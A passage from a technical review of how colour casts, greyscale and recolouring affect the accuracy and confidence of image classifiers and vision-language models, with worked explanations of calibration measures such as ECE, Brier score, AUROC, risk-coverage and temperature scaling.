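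The researchers didn't have ImageNet's raw sensor data, so they imitated the camera's colour processing. They took 1,797 correctly colour-balanced photographs, each with ten real renderings, and calculated the colour transformation that produced each rendering. For each ImageNet picture, they found the 25 photographs with the most similar colours, took a weighted average of their transformations that favoured the closest matches, and applied the result.

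| Classifier | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | −11.2 |
| VGG-16 | −10.4 |
| VGG-19 | −10.2 |
| GoogLeNet | −10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | −11.1 |
| ResNet-101 | −10.9 |

These classifiers date from 2012 to 2015, so the numbers don't show how current models perform. Still, the losses are strikingly similar, even though ResNet-101 is much more accurate than AlexNet on ordinary pictures.

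The averages probably understate the effect of a strong colour cast. Afifi and Brown note that one of the five temperatures will usually look much like the correct one. If a fifth of the versions did no harm, ResNet-50's average loss of 11.1 points means it lost an average of about 14 points on the rest.

The five temperatures also don't test blue and orange casts equally. Photographers often compare colour temperatures in mireds, a million divided by the temperature in kelvin, because equal steps in mireds look roughly equal. For a photograph taken in 5500 K daylight, the 2850 K setting shifts the colour 169 mireds towards blue, while the 7500 K setting shifts it only 48 towards orange. Most ordinary daylight photographs in the test would therefore have had strong blue casts but only mild orange ones. A lamp-lit kitchen photographed on a daylight setting has a strong orange cast instead.

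Afifi and Brown also ran a smaller test with real camera data. They took 518 raw photographs of objects from the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and rendered them with various white-balance settings. AlexNet's accuracy was 79.2% with automatic white balance and 73.4% with the other settings. Correcting the colours before classification raised the lower figure to 77.2%. The loss of 5.8 points is well below the 13.6 points AlexNet lost when imitation colour casts were applied to CIFAR-10's own test pictures. The two tests used different pictures, so the imitation casts may not explain the difference, but it is a reason to include some real renderings in a test.

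Afifi and Brown measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the classifiers' confidence fell too. A small result in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) also covers only accuracy. When the colour of the lighting varied, the original CLIP's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.3%, and a version trained on two billion images stayed at 31.9%. Changing the object's pose cut both to about 16%. Coloured light may therefore reduce accuracy much less than the ImageNet figures suggest, at least for models trained on large and varied collections of web pictures.

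### When colour is a clue to the label

Colour is often a legitimate clue to what an object is, although the object's label has so far been treated as independent of it. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) noticed that a ResNet-50 trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 often confused maples with oaks. The maples in the dataset tended to have red or yellow autumn leaves, while the oaks were mostly green. To test whether leaf colour influenced the classifier, they recoloured images of five maples and five oaks by hand.

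Recolouring turned three of the maples from autumn colours to green, and the classifier relabelled two of them as oaks and one as a willow. It had labelled a fourth maple as an oak, but labelled it correctly after recolouring. The fifth was a green maple that it had already labelled correctly, and recolouring raised the probability of "maple" only from 14.62% to 15.67%. The classifier relabelled two of the five oaks as maples. It still labelled the other three as oaks, but with a higher probability of "maple" than before.

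Ten hand-picked images tested on one classifier show that leaf colour can change a label, but they are far too few to show how often it does or how well the scores predict it. The fifth maple's score barely changed even though the picture changed visibly. Its label was correct but scored only about 0.15, so a small change in score doesn't indicate whether the original score was right.

Using leaf colour isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of maples and oaks, with red leaves on 70% of the maples and 10% of the oaks, and a classifier that can't tell them apart by shape. The chance that a green tree is a maple is

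$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.90} = 0.25$$

so the classifier should call it an oak with a confidence of 0.75. On this collection it would be right 75% of the time when it did so. Now give it photographs taken in summer, when every tree is green. It calls all of them oaks with the same 0.75, but half are maples. Nothing is wrong with the colours in these pictures, and the classifier is overconfident by 25 points because colour no longer means what it did in training.

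CLIP is also less accurate on pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) combined nine colours with 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable into phrases such as "purple lemon", then collected web pictures for each phrase and removed irrelevant results. The accuracy of a small CLIP model fell from 81.02% on the standard test pictures to 51.25% on the new ones. The paper attributes the whole fall to colour, but some of it could have another cause, because the new pictures were different photographs, not recoloured copies, and a purple lemon on the web may be a drawing or an unusual variety. This test also measured only accuracy, not confidence.

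### Recolouring tests of vision-language models

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the largest of these recolouring tests. They chose 493 pictures with multiple-choice questions whose answers don't depend on colour, and made nine versions of each by shifting the hue 90, 180 or 270 degrees around the colour wheel across the whole image, on the object the question is about, or on the largest region unrelated to the question.

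A model counts as robust on a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine recoloured versions. By this measure InternVL2.5-78B scored 86.2%, Gemini 2 Flash 70.7% and GPT-4o 46.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy on individual images could be anywhere from 46.2%, if it failed all ten versions of each remaining picture, to 94.6%, if it failed only one version of each. The measure also doesn't separate pictures that a model got wrong in their original colours from those it got wrong only after recolouring.

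GPT-4o's score rose to 69.9% when the prompt asked it to reason before answering. Liang and colleagues suggest that reasoning probably makes the model more confident in correct answers. They didn't measure confidence, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check. The models they tested are also well behind current ones.

Hue shifts are a poor imitation of a camera's colour cast. Shifting the hue turns a red mug green but leaves white paper white, because white has no hue to shift. A white-balance error tints the paper too, and a hue-shifted picture lacks that clue that the colours are wrong. Hue shifts are better suited to testing whether a model depends on an object having its usual colour.

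Recolouring can also make a task easier without changing the right answer. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) gave random colours to shapes that models had to count. GPT-4o and GLM4.5v became more accurate, possibly because the colours made neighbouring shapes easier to tell apart, while Ernie 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B became much less accurate. If confidence tracked correctness, it would rise on the coloured shapes for the first two models and fall for the others. The test reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

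Models can give the wrong colour for objects in greyscale images. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) converted pictures of 708 kinds of object to greyscale and asked three models what colour the object in the image was. The expected answer was grey, but Molmo was right for only 23.4% of the objects, PaliGemma for 17.3% and mPLUG for 14.9%. The models may have answered with the object's usual colour instead.

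*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) found more direct evidence of this habit with partly coloured pictures. When only 20% of the image had the object's usual colour, every model tested gave that colour as the answer for most objects. People shown images with 20% colouring answered "white" about 70% of the time. With plain shapes, which have no usual colour, the models' answers resembled people's.

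A model that calls a grey banana yellow because bananas are usually yellow may give "yellow" a high token probability, even though the image contains no evidence of that colour. The answer is wrong if the question is about the colour in the image, but probably right if it is about the real banana that someone photographed.

Liang and colleagues also converted the images in their colour-dependent questions to greyscale. Accuracy fell for most models on most tasks, as expected. But on questions about colour illusions and camouflaged objects, most models did better without colour, because the colours had misled them. Lowering confidence on every greyscale picture would therefore be a crude rule. Here too, they reported accuracy rather than confidence. Greyscale copies of modern photographs are also only a partial substitute for real black-and-white photographs from the 1920s, which may be faded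 or scratched and show unfamiliar objects.

### Confidence under colour change

A few tests of classifiers did measure confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially robust ones, which resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool them. It reported results on CIFAR-10-C, a smaller counterpart to ImageNet-C, for each type of damage at severity 4. The robust classifiers were generally much less overconfident, but they did worse than ordinary ones on fog, brightness, contrast and saturation, which all change an image's range of colours.

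The paper calls this second result a failure of calibration, but it comes from ROC curves, the curves behind AUROC, which measure how well scores rank outputs. So on these colour changes the robust classifiers could have lower confidence scores that were worse at separating right labels from wrong ones, a problem that a check for overconfidence alone would have missed.

Two other papers include colour or brightness changes mainly to study how to measure calibration. *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) tests recalibrated classifiers on CIFAR-10-C's saturation images. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes a replacement for ECE and tests it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures brightened or darkened by up to 50%. Neither paper compares questions that depend on colour with questions that don't.

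*Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) comes close to testing confidence scores under a colour change that leaves the right answer the same. It used a CLIP-type model to find defects in manufactured objects, and measured how well the model's scores ranked defective areas above sound ones. Shifting the hue changed the results by up to 15% for some objects, such as pills and metal nuts. Pictures of screws were unaffected because they were already grey. However, these scores rank parts of an image by how defective they look, rather than ranking a model's answers by how likely they are to be right.

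There is less evidence on confidence for models that write text. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier work had compared a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence on the same answers under any kind of image degradation.

### Skin tone

Classifiers that diagnose skin conditions from photographs face both kinds of colour change at once. Skin tone doesn't change whether a mole is benign or malignant, but redness is evidence of inflammation and can be much less visible on dark skin. An orange cast from a white-balance error can also make pale skin look inflamed.

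Scores that are calibrated over all patients can still be too low for light skin and too high for dark skin, just as a score of 0.70 was too low for sharp photographs and too high for dark ones. The stricter requirement, which Moskvichev and Sejdinovic discuss for groups such as race or gender, is that scores match accuracy within each group $a$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p,\ A = a) = p$$

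*CRS-Bench* (2026) gives a reason to check calibration on skin images separately from diagnostic accuracy. Damaging pictures from ISIC, a skin-lesion image collection, raised the ECE of two medical models, MedGemma by 0.113 and MedSigLIP by 0.094, although both still distinguished the diagnoses well. An average over all patients can't show whether the rise was the same for light and dark skin.

A test that compares results by skin tone should take each patient's tone from their records or an in-person examination. If a tester estimates it from the photograph, a colour cast can put a patient in the wrong group, and differences between the groups will then be partly due to the camera.

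### A test that separates the two kinds of question

A test of confidence under colour change can start with a fixed set of good photographs, ideally with raw files so that real camera software can render them. Some should come from lamp-lit rooms and some from daylight, so that the set includes both strong orange and strong blue casts. The tester renders each photograph with the correct white balance and then with errors of, say, 40, 80 and 160 mireds in each direction, keeping the photo-finishing style and file compression the same. A greyscale copy brings the total to eight versions of each photograph.

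Each picture needs at least one question whose answer doesn't depend on colour, such as what the object is or how many there are, and one whose answer does, such as whether the kettle is steel or copper, or whether the tomato is ripe. Questions where colour is a clue but doesn't settle the answer, such as identifying a maple or a lemon, belong in a third group. If people group the questions before any model answers them, nobody can move a question to another group because its result is awkward. Other people can check the grouping by answering from the greyscale copies, since a question that they answer just as well without colour doesn't depend on it.

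For questions about colour, the instructions must say whether the answer is the object's real colour or its colour in the file. "White" and "orange" can both be correct for a white shirt under an orange cast. Most people who ask what colour their shirt is want its real colour, so that is usually the better choice. The model should also be allowed to answer that the picture doesn't show the real colour.

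A study needs to report accuracy and average confidence separately for each group of questions and each strength of colour cast. Suppose a strong orange cast lowers a model's average confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 on both object and colour questions, while its accuracy falls from 90% to 88% on objects and from 90% to 50% on colours. The model is now underconfident by 8 points on objects and overconfident by 30 points on colours. With equal numbers of each question, the pooled figures are a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 69%, which would hide the underconfidence on objects and understate the overconfidence on colours.

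The tester can sort the claims in a whole description in the same way. In "a copper kettle beside two lemons", the kettle and the number two don't depend on colour, "copper" does, and "lemons" partly does. The tester should also ask the model for a separate confidence score for each claim.

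## Recording the scores and computing whether they track correctness

Each answer a model gives about a photograph becomes one row in a results file. The row should hold the photograph's name, any damage or colour change, the question, the model's whole reply, whether the answer was right, and every confidence score the model gives.

For some confidence scores, the tester should record more than the final number. With a classifier, the tester should save the raw scores for every label, since softmax discards their overall level. With a CLIP-type model, the tester should save the list of phrases along with the similarities. If the score is agreement between repeated answers, the tester should save all of the answers so that someone can later check which ones were treated as the same.

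### Asking for a number and reading it

To get stated confidence, Borszukovszki and colleagues added "please rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%" to each question and described the format they wanted. The wording of such a prompt can affect whether a model returns a number at all. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tried three prompts that asked a model to choose among four foods. The first included a worked example with the answer "pizza" and a confidence of 85, the second spelled out the format, and the third only sketched it. In a pilot on 20 photographs, a Qwen2-VL model with 7 billion parameters returned a usable number 100% of the time with each of the first two prompts and 55% of the time with the third.

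A prompt that works on one model can fail on another. With the worked example, the 2-billion-parameter version gave a usable number in 99% of its replies, but only 64% after Ferdous compressed it to save memory. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, also by Ferdous, piloted its prompts on five photographs, which is too few because a prompt that works 60% of the time would still succeed on all five about one time in thirteen.

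The worked example may also influence the answer. A model given "85" in the example might answer with a similar number, and according to the same paper, the prompt could partly explain its model's nearly constant 0.90. A tester can check by running some photographs twice, once with 85 in the example and once with 30. If the stated confidence changes with the example, it doesn't depend only on the photograph.

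Software then has to find the number in the reply. Ferdous's rule takes up to three digits after the word "Confidence:" and divides by 100. That works for "Confidence: 85", but it would record "Confidence: 0.9" as 0 and "Confidence: 9/10" as 0.09. With a rule like this, some of the lowest scores will probably be misreadings, so those replies should be checked by eye.

When a reply has no usable number, the tester should leave the score blank, since filling in 0 or the average would invent data. The tester should also report the share of usable replies for each condition (each kind and severity of damage). If a model states a confidence for 95 of 100 clear photographs but only 60 of 100 dark ones, and the missing 40 include most of its errors, the remaining scores for dark photographs would look better than they should.

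A reply without a number can still contain a right answer. Ferdous's models sometimes wrote only "Beignets", and *Bigger or Cheaper?* checks the whole text of such replies so that a model doesn't lose credit for ignoring the format. Marking rules may greatly affect the reported accuracy. The two Ferdous papers report accuracies of 0.60 and 0.22 for the same 2-billion-parameter model at the same severity of low light, and different marking rules are one possible cause. Saving the whole reply lets other people mark it again.

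Models tend to state a few round numbers over and over, which produces many tied scores. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, get a finer score from models whose token probabilities they can read. They ask for a whole number from 0 to 10, but instead of keeping only the number that the model writes, they average all eleven, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mu = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\, P(C = c)$$

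If a model gives "9" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.3 and "5" 0.1, the weighted average is 8.3, which is divided by 10 to give a score of 0.83. Another reply of "9" might score 0.88, so the two replies no longer tie.

### Refusals

Borszukovszki and colleagues marked a refusal as neither right nor wrong and recorded no confidence score for it. They point out that excluding refusals can lower the measured miscalibration. For example, the model described earlier named the object in 60 of 100 dark photographs, got 48 right, and declined to answer for the other 40. If it stated a confidence of 0.90 every time it answered, its confidence would be 0.10 above its accuracy on those 60. If the instructions had forced it to guess at the other 40 with the same confidence, and it had got four right, the gap across all 100 would have been 0.38.

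A model that may refuse can't be compared directly with one that must answer. Ferdous acknowledges that a multiple-choice format forces an answer and so can't show refusals. The log should also record the reason for each refusal, because some refusals don't reflect how sure the model was of its answer. In the study by Borszukovszki and colleagues, Gemini declined to answer in eight cases because of its safety settings, most likely because it misclassified a distorted picture as explicit.

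### Averaging token probability over the right words

Ferdous computes token probability as an ordinary average over the answer. If the answer has $T$ tokens, and the model gave token $y_t$ a probability based on the image and prompt $x$ and the tokens before it, the score is

$$c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The average token probability must cover only the answer. Suppose a model names a dish in two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90, for a score of 0.70. It then states its confidence in a line of four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.98. Averaging over all six tokens raises the score to 0.89, mostly because the format of the confidence line is easy to predict. As Ferdous explains, including that line also makes any comparison between token probability and stated confidence circular, because the token probability score then includes the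 words that state the confidence.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, uses the geometric mean instead:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

The geometric mean responds more strongly than the ordinary average to a single improbable token. For the thirteen-token description with one doubtful word, the ordinary average is 0.93 and the geometric mean is 0.89. Both are too high to reveal the doubtful word, so for descriptions it helps to save every token's probability and look separately at the words that name the object.

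Erol also warns that improbable tokens accumulate in long captions, which can make a model look underconfident. For a yes-or-no question, Erol adds, the probability of the whole reply depends on both the model's confidence in the answer and how natural the wording is, so the probability of the first token alone would be a cleaner measure.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 clear photographs and 60 of 100 dark ones, and gives each answer two confidence scores. Score A is always 0.90. Score B is 0.80 when the answer is right and 0.60 when it is wrong. Real scores are never as simple as B, but these numbers are easy to check by hand.

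To draw a reliability diagram, the tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Scores are calibrated where the points lie on the diagonal, overconfident where they lie below it and underconfident where they lie above it. Score A gives a single point, which is on the diagonal for clear photographs and far below it for dark ones. Score B gives two points in both conditions, one at 0.80 confidence with 100% accuracy and one at 0.60 confidence with 0% accuracy.

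Guo and colleagues note that a reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds. Even after Borszukovszki and colleagues pooled all severities of a corruption, most of their bins held only one or two answers, so they cut the number of bins to four. A bin with a single right answer appears as 100% accuracy and can't have an error bar, although it is the least reliable point on the graph. Printing the number of answers beside each point shows readers which bins are this small.

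ECE reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For score A, every answer falls in one bin. On clear photographs, accuracy and confidence are both 0.90, so ECE is 0. On dark photographs, accuracy is 0.60, so ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. For score B on clear photographs, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for 90% of the answers and 0.60 for the other 10%, so ECE is 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24. On dark photographs, the same gaps apply to 60% and 40% of the answers, so ECE is 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36.

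By this measure A beats B in both conditions, although B identifies every error and A identifies none. When a score is constant, ECE depends only on how far the accuracy is from that constant. Erol found this in a real model, whose token probability stayed at about 0.999. Its ECE was 0.443 on questions, where its accuracy was 55.6%, and 0.087 on captions, where its measured accuracy was about 91%.

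ECE also drops the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy next to it shows the direction of the error on average.

*V-ECE* (2026) notes that the ECE estimate depends on both the number of bins and their placement. With ten bins, score B has an ECE of 0.30 over all 200 photographs. With two bins divided at 0.50, all its scores land in the same bin. The average score is 0.75, which is also the model's overall accuracy, so ECE falls to 0.

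Small samples distort ECE even when the bins are sensible. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins each time. ECE was regularly large even though the true calibration error was zero, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction. If a calibrated model scores ten answers at 0.9, it will often get eight or ten of them right instead of nine, and the gap averages about 0.07. With 100 answers in the bin, it averages about 0.02.

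Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. They also propose using as many of these bins as possible without accuracy falling from one bin to the next. Equal-count bins suit stated confidence less well. If 80 of 100 replies give 0.90, dividing the replies into ten equal groups means splitting identical scores arbitrarily. Grouping replies by stated score is simpler, provided that results for rare scores aren't given too much weight.

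### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence score $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. On clear photographs, each of score A's 90 right answers contributes 0.01 and each of its 10 wrong ones 0.81, for an average of 0.09. Score B's right answers contribute 0.04 each and its wrong ones 0.36, for an average of 0.072. On dark photographs, A gets 0.33 and B gets 0.168. B has the better Brier score in both conditions, even on the clear photographs where A has a perfect ECE, because the Brier score improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

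The Brier score is harder to compare between conditions. A model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy gets a Brier score of 0.09 when it is 90% accurate and 0.24 when it is 60% accurate. A higher Brier score on dark photographs than on clear ones may therefore mean only that the questions were harder, not that the confidence scores were worse.

Some papers use a different version for classifiers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines the score as the sum of squared differences over all the labels, not just the chosen one. For the daylight kettle, with "teapot" at 0.91, "kettle" at 0.07 and "jug" at 0.02, the first version gives 0.83 and the second 1.69. A reader has to know which version a paper used before comparing its figures with those from other papers.

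### AUROC

To compute AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one. A pair earns 1 point if the right answer has the higher score, half a point if the scores tie, and nothing otherwise. With $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{right}} \;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

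The dark photographs give 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All of them tie under score A, so its AUROC is 0.5. Under score B, the right answer scores higher in every pair, so its AUROC is 1.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so dividing all of score B's values by ten would leave its AUROC at 1. But the level of the scores is easier to fix than the ranking. Someone who has tested score B can replace 0.80 with 1 and 0.60 with 0, but no replacement can make a constant score separate correct answers from errors. *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports a stated confidence that was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.011, but barely separated correct answers from errors, with an AUROC of 0.56.

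AUROC also ignores accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues warn that some ways of producing a confidence score change the classifier itself, and can raise AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. Adding photographs to the test can do the same. If a tester adds 20 completely black pictures and a model gets them all wrong with very low confidence, its AUROC will usually rise even though its scores on the other photographs have not changed.

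### Risk and coverage

A person who discards low-scoring answers wants to know how many answers will be left and how many of those will be wrong. For a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of answers that score at least $\tau$, and risk is the share of those that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}{n} \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\ \text{answer } i \text{ wrong}\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}$$

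Selective accuracy is 1 minus the risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves. On dark photographs, a threshold of 0.70 on score B keeps 60% of the answers, all of them correct, while keeping every answer raises the risk to 0.40. Score A never varies, so any threshold on it keeps either all the answers or none.

The area under this curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. If the points are joined with straight lines, as Jaeger and colleagues do, score A gets 0.40 on dark photographs and score B gets 0.08. Answers with tied scores must count as a single step. Jaeger and colleagues found earlier software that treated each tied answer as a separate step, so the order of rows in the file affected the curve. Score A, which is constant, could then look as good as B if the rows were in a favourable order.

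| | A, clear | A, dark | A, pooled | B, clear | B, dark | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.072 | 0.168 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

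Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure for finding errors, because it reflects both how many errors a model makes and how well its score separates them from correct answers. Ferdous prefers AUROC. The argument for AURC is strongest when someone is choosing between whole systems. When one model is compared on clear and dark photographs, AURC mixes changes in accuracy with changes in ranking. In the table, score B ranks every correct answer above every error in both conditions, but its AURC is sixteen times higher in the dark because the model makes more errors there. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy shows ranking quality and error rate separately.

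### Why each condition needs its own row

If a tester pools good and bad photographs, underconfidence on the good ones can cancel overconfidence on the bad ones, even in ECE. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.90, and it is right on all of 100 clear photographs and on 80 of 100 dark ones. Its ECE is 0.10 in each condition but 0 over all 200 photographs. For a single summary number, the average of the separate ECEs, 0.10, is safer.

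Pooling can also make ranking look better than it is. Suppose the model that is 90% accurate on clear photographs and 60% accurate on dark ones had a third score, always 0.90 on clear photographs and 0.60 on dark ones. This score is perfectly calibrated in each condition, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either, so AUROC is 0.5 in both. Over all 200 photographs, AUROC is 0.70 because most of the errors are in the dark group. The score would help someone decide whether to turn on the lamp, but not which of the model's answers to trust when comparing two dark photographs.

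Yang and colleagues test whether a model's confidence depends on the reasoning it has just written, which neither ECE nor AUROC detects. A model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on easy and hard questions, without checking its work on the particular question. The test compares the model's confidence with the reasoning visible and with it hidden. If the confidence stays the same, the model wasn't using the reasoning. For one model trained to be calibrated, confidence was on average slightly higher with the reasoning hidden, although its ECE was only 0.081.

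Their tests use mathematical and other reasoning questions. A score that ignored the written reasoning could still depend on the image. For photographs, a tester could adapt the idea by replacing the picture with a blank one and asking for confidence in the same answer. If the score barely changes, it probably reflects the question more than the photograph.

### How many photographs are enough

Every measure in these tests is an estimate from a sample. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ photographs, the usual 95% interval is about

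$$p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 photographs and 90% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is 6 percentage points either way, or 84% to 96%. A gap of 5 points between confidence and accuracy could easily be due to chance. Using four times as many photographs halves the interval, and narrowing it to 1 point either way takes about 3,500. The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. A model that makes no errors on 100 photographs could still have an error rate of around 3%.

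Using the same photographs in both conditions gives a more precise comparison. In the earlier example, darkening 100 photographs turned 22 right labels wrong and 4 wrong ones right. The 95% interval for the resulting 18-point fall in accuracy extends about 9 points either way. It would extend about 12 points either way with a different set of 100 photographs in each condition.

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mainly on the number of errors, because those errors are a sample of all the mistakes the model might make. The table gives the range in which AUROC would fall 95% of the time if scores were assigned at random, without ties.

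| Wrong answers | Right answers | AUROC of a useless score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

The last row has fifty times as many photographs as the one above it but only a slightly narrower range. A model that is 99% accurate needs about 5,000 photographs to produce those 50 errors. Harder questions or more severe damage produce the same number of errors from fewer photographs, but the AUROC then describes those harder cases.

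Researchers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around AUROC. Given 100 results, a program draws 100 at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It computes AUROC on this set, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

The bootstrap resamples only the errors already in the data. If only one of 100 results is an error, about 37% of the new sets contain no errors and so have no AUROC. The rest contain one or more copies of that error, all with the same score. The interval therefore reflects some variation among the right answers but none among the wrong ones, which makes it far too narrow.

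*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* reports an AUROC of 0.92 for token probability on clean photographs, with a bootstrap interval of 0.86 to 0.97. But accuracy was 0.99 on about 100 photographs, so the AUROC depends on roughly one error, and a score unrelated to correctness would do at least as well about 9% of the time. For stated confidence on strongly rotated photographs, the interval was 0.50 to 0.50, which makes the estimate look perfectly certain.

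The paper calls the difference between its two scores "statistically robust" in four conditions, but accuracy was 0.99 in all four, with only one error in each. All four conditions use the same photographs, so the error could even be the same dish each time. The broader finding may well be right, since token probability also did better in several conditions with more errors, but these four are the weakest evidence for it. Printing the number of errors beside each AUROC would let readers see this.

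The number of rows in the results file can also overstate the evidence. That paper's 3,800 predictions come from two models and 19 versions of the same 100 photographs. An unusual dish may be hard in every version, so its rows are not independent. A bootstrap that combines conditions should draw whole photographs, each with all of its versions, rather than single rows.

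## What tests of image classifiers have found, and what recalibration repairs

Much of what researchers believe about classifier confidence on damaged photographs goes back to tests that Ovadia and colleagues ran in 2019. They trained one ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 damaged versions of its test set. They compared the plain softmax score with several methods meant to improve it, including temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles. Temperature scaling rescales the raw scores after training. Dropout runs the network on each picture many times, switching off different random parts each time, and averages the results. Their ensemble averaged the probabilities from ten separately trained networks.

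Accuracy fell as the damage grew, and calibration got worse under every method. Each cell in the table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the damaged versions of a test set.

| Method | ECE on damaged CIFAR-10 | ECE on damaged ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 |
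| Dropout | 0.021, 0.034, 0.174 | 0.017, 0.043, 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031, 0.037, 0.110 | 0.022, 0.032, 0.053 |

With plain softmax, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of at least 29 percentage points on the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions. Temperature scaling lowered every figure in its row, but the percentage reduction was smaller where the error was larger. It cut the median error by 61% and the upper quartile by 38% on CIFAR-10, and by 29% and 21% on ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on undamaged pictures and found that the ECE was low on mildly damaged pictures but much higher on severely damaged ones.

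### Temperature scaling, step by step

Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling in 2017, and it is still the usual first repair because it needs only one fitted number. Someone sets aside labelled photographs that the classifier didn't train on and saves its raw scores for them. A program then divides all of those scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

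Temperature scaling tests different values of $T$ and keeps the one with the lowest average loss, using the same loss as training. It then divides the raw scores of every new photograph by that $T$. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between raw scores and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it.

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "teapot" and "kettle". On clear photographs, its two raw scores always differ by 3, which softmax converts into a confidence of 0.95, but the classifier is right only 90% of the time.

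| Temperature | Confidence on clear photographs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.95 | 0.349 |
| 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.351 |

The loss is lowest at 1.37, where confidence matches accuracy.

If the classifier is then given dark photographs, on which its raw scores are 2.5 apart and it is right 60% of the time, its uncorrected confidence is 0.92. Dividing the scores by 1.37 lowers that to 0.86, which is still 26 points too high. A temperature fitted on the dark photographs alone would be 6.2. It would lower confidence on them to 0.60, but it would also lower confidence on the clear photographs to 0.62, which is 28 points too low. Fitting on an equal mixture of the two gives a temperature of 2.36. Confidence is then 0.78 on the clear photographs, 12 points too low, and 0.74 on the dark ones, 14 points too high.

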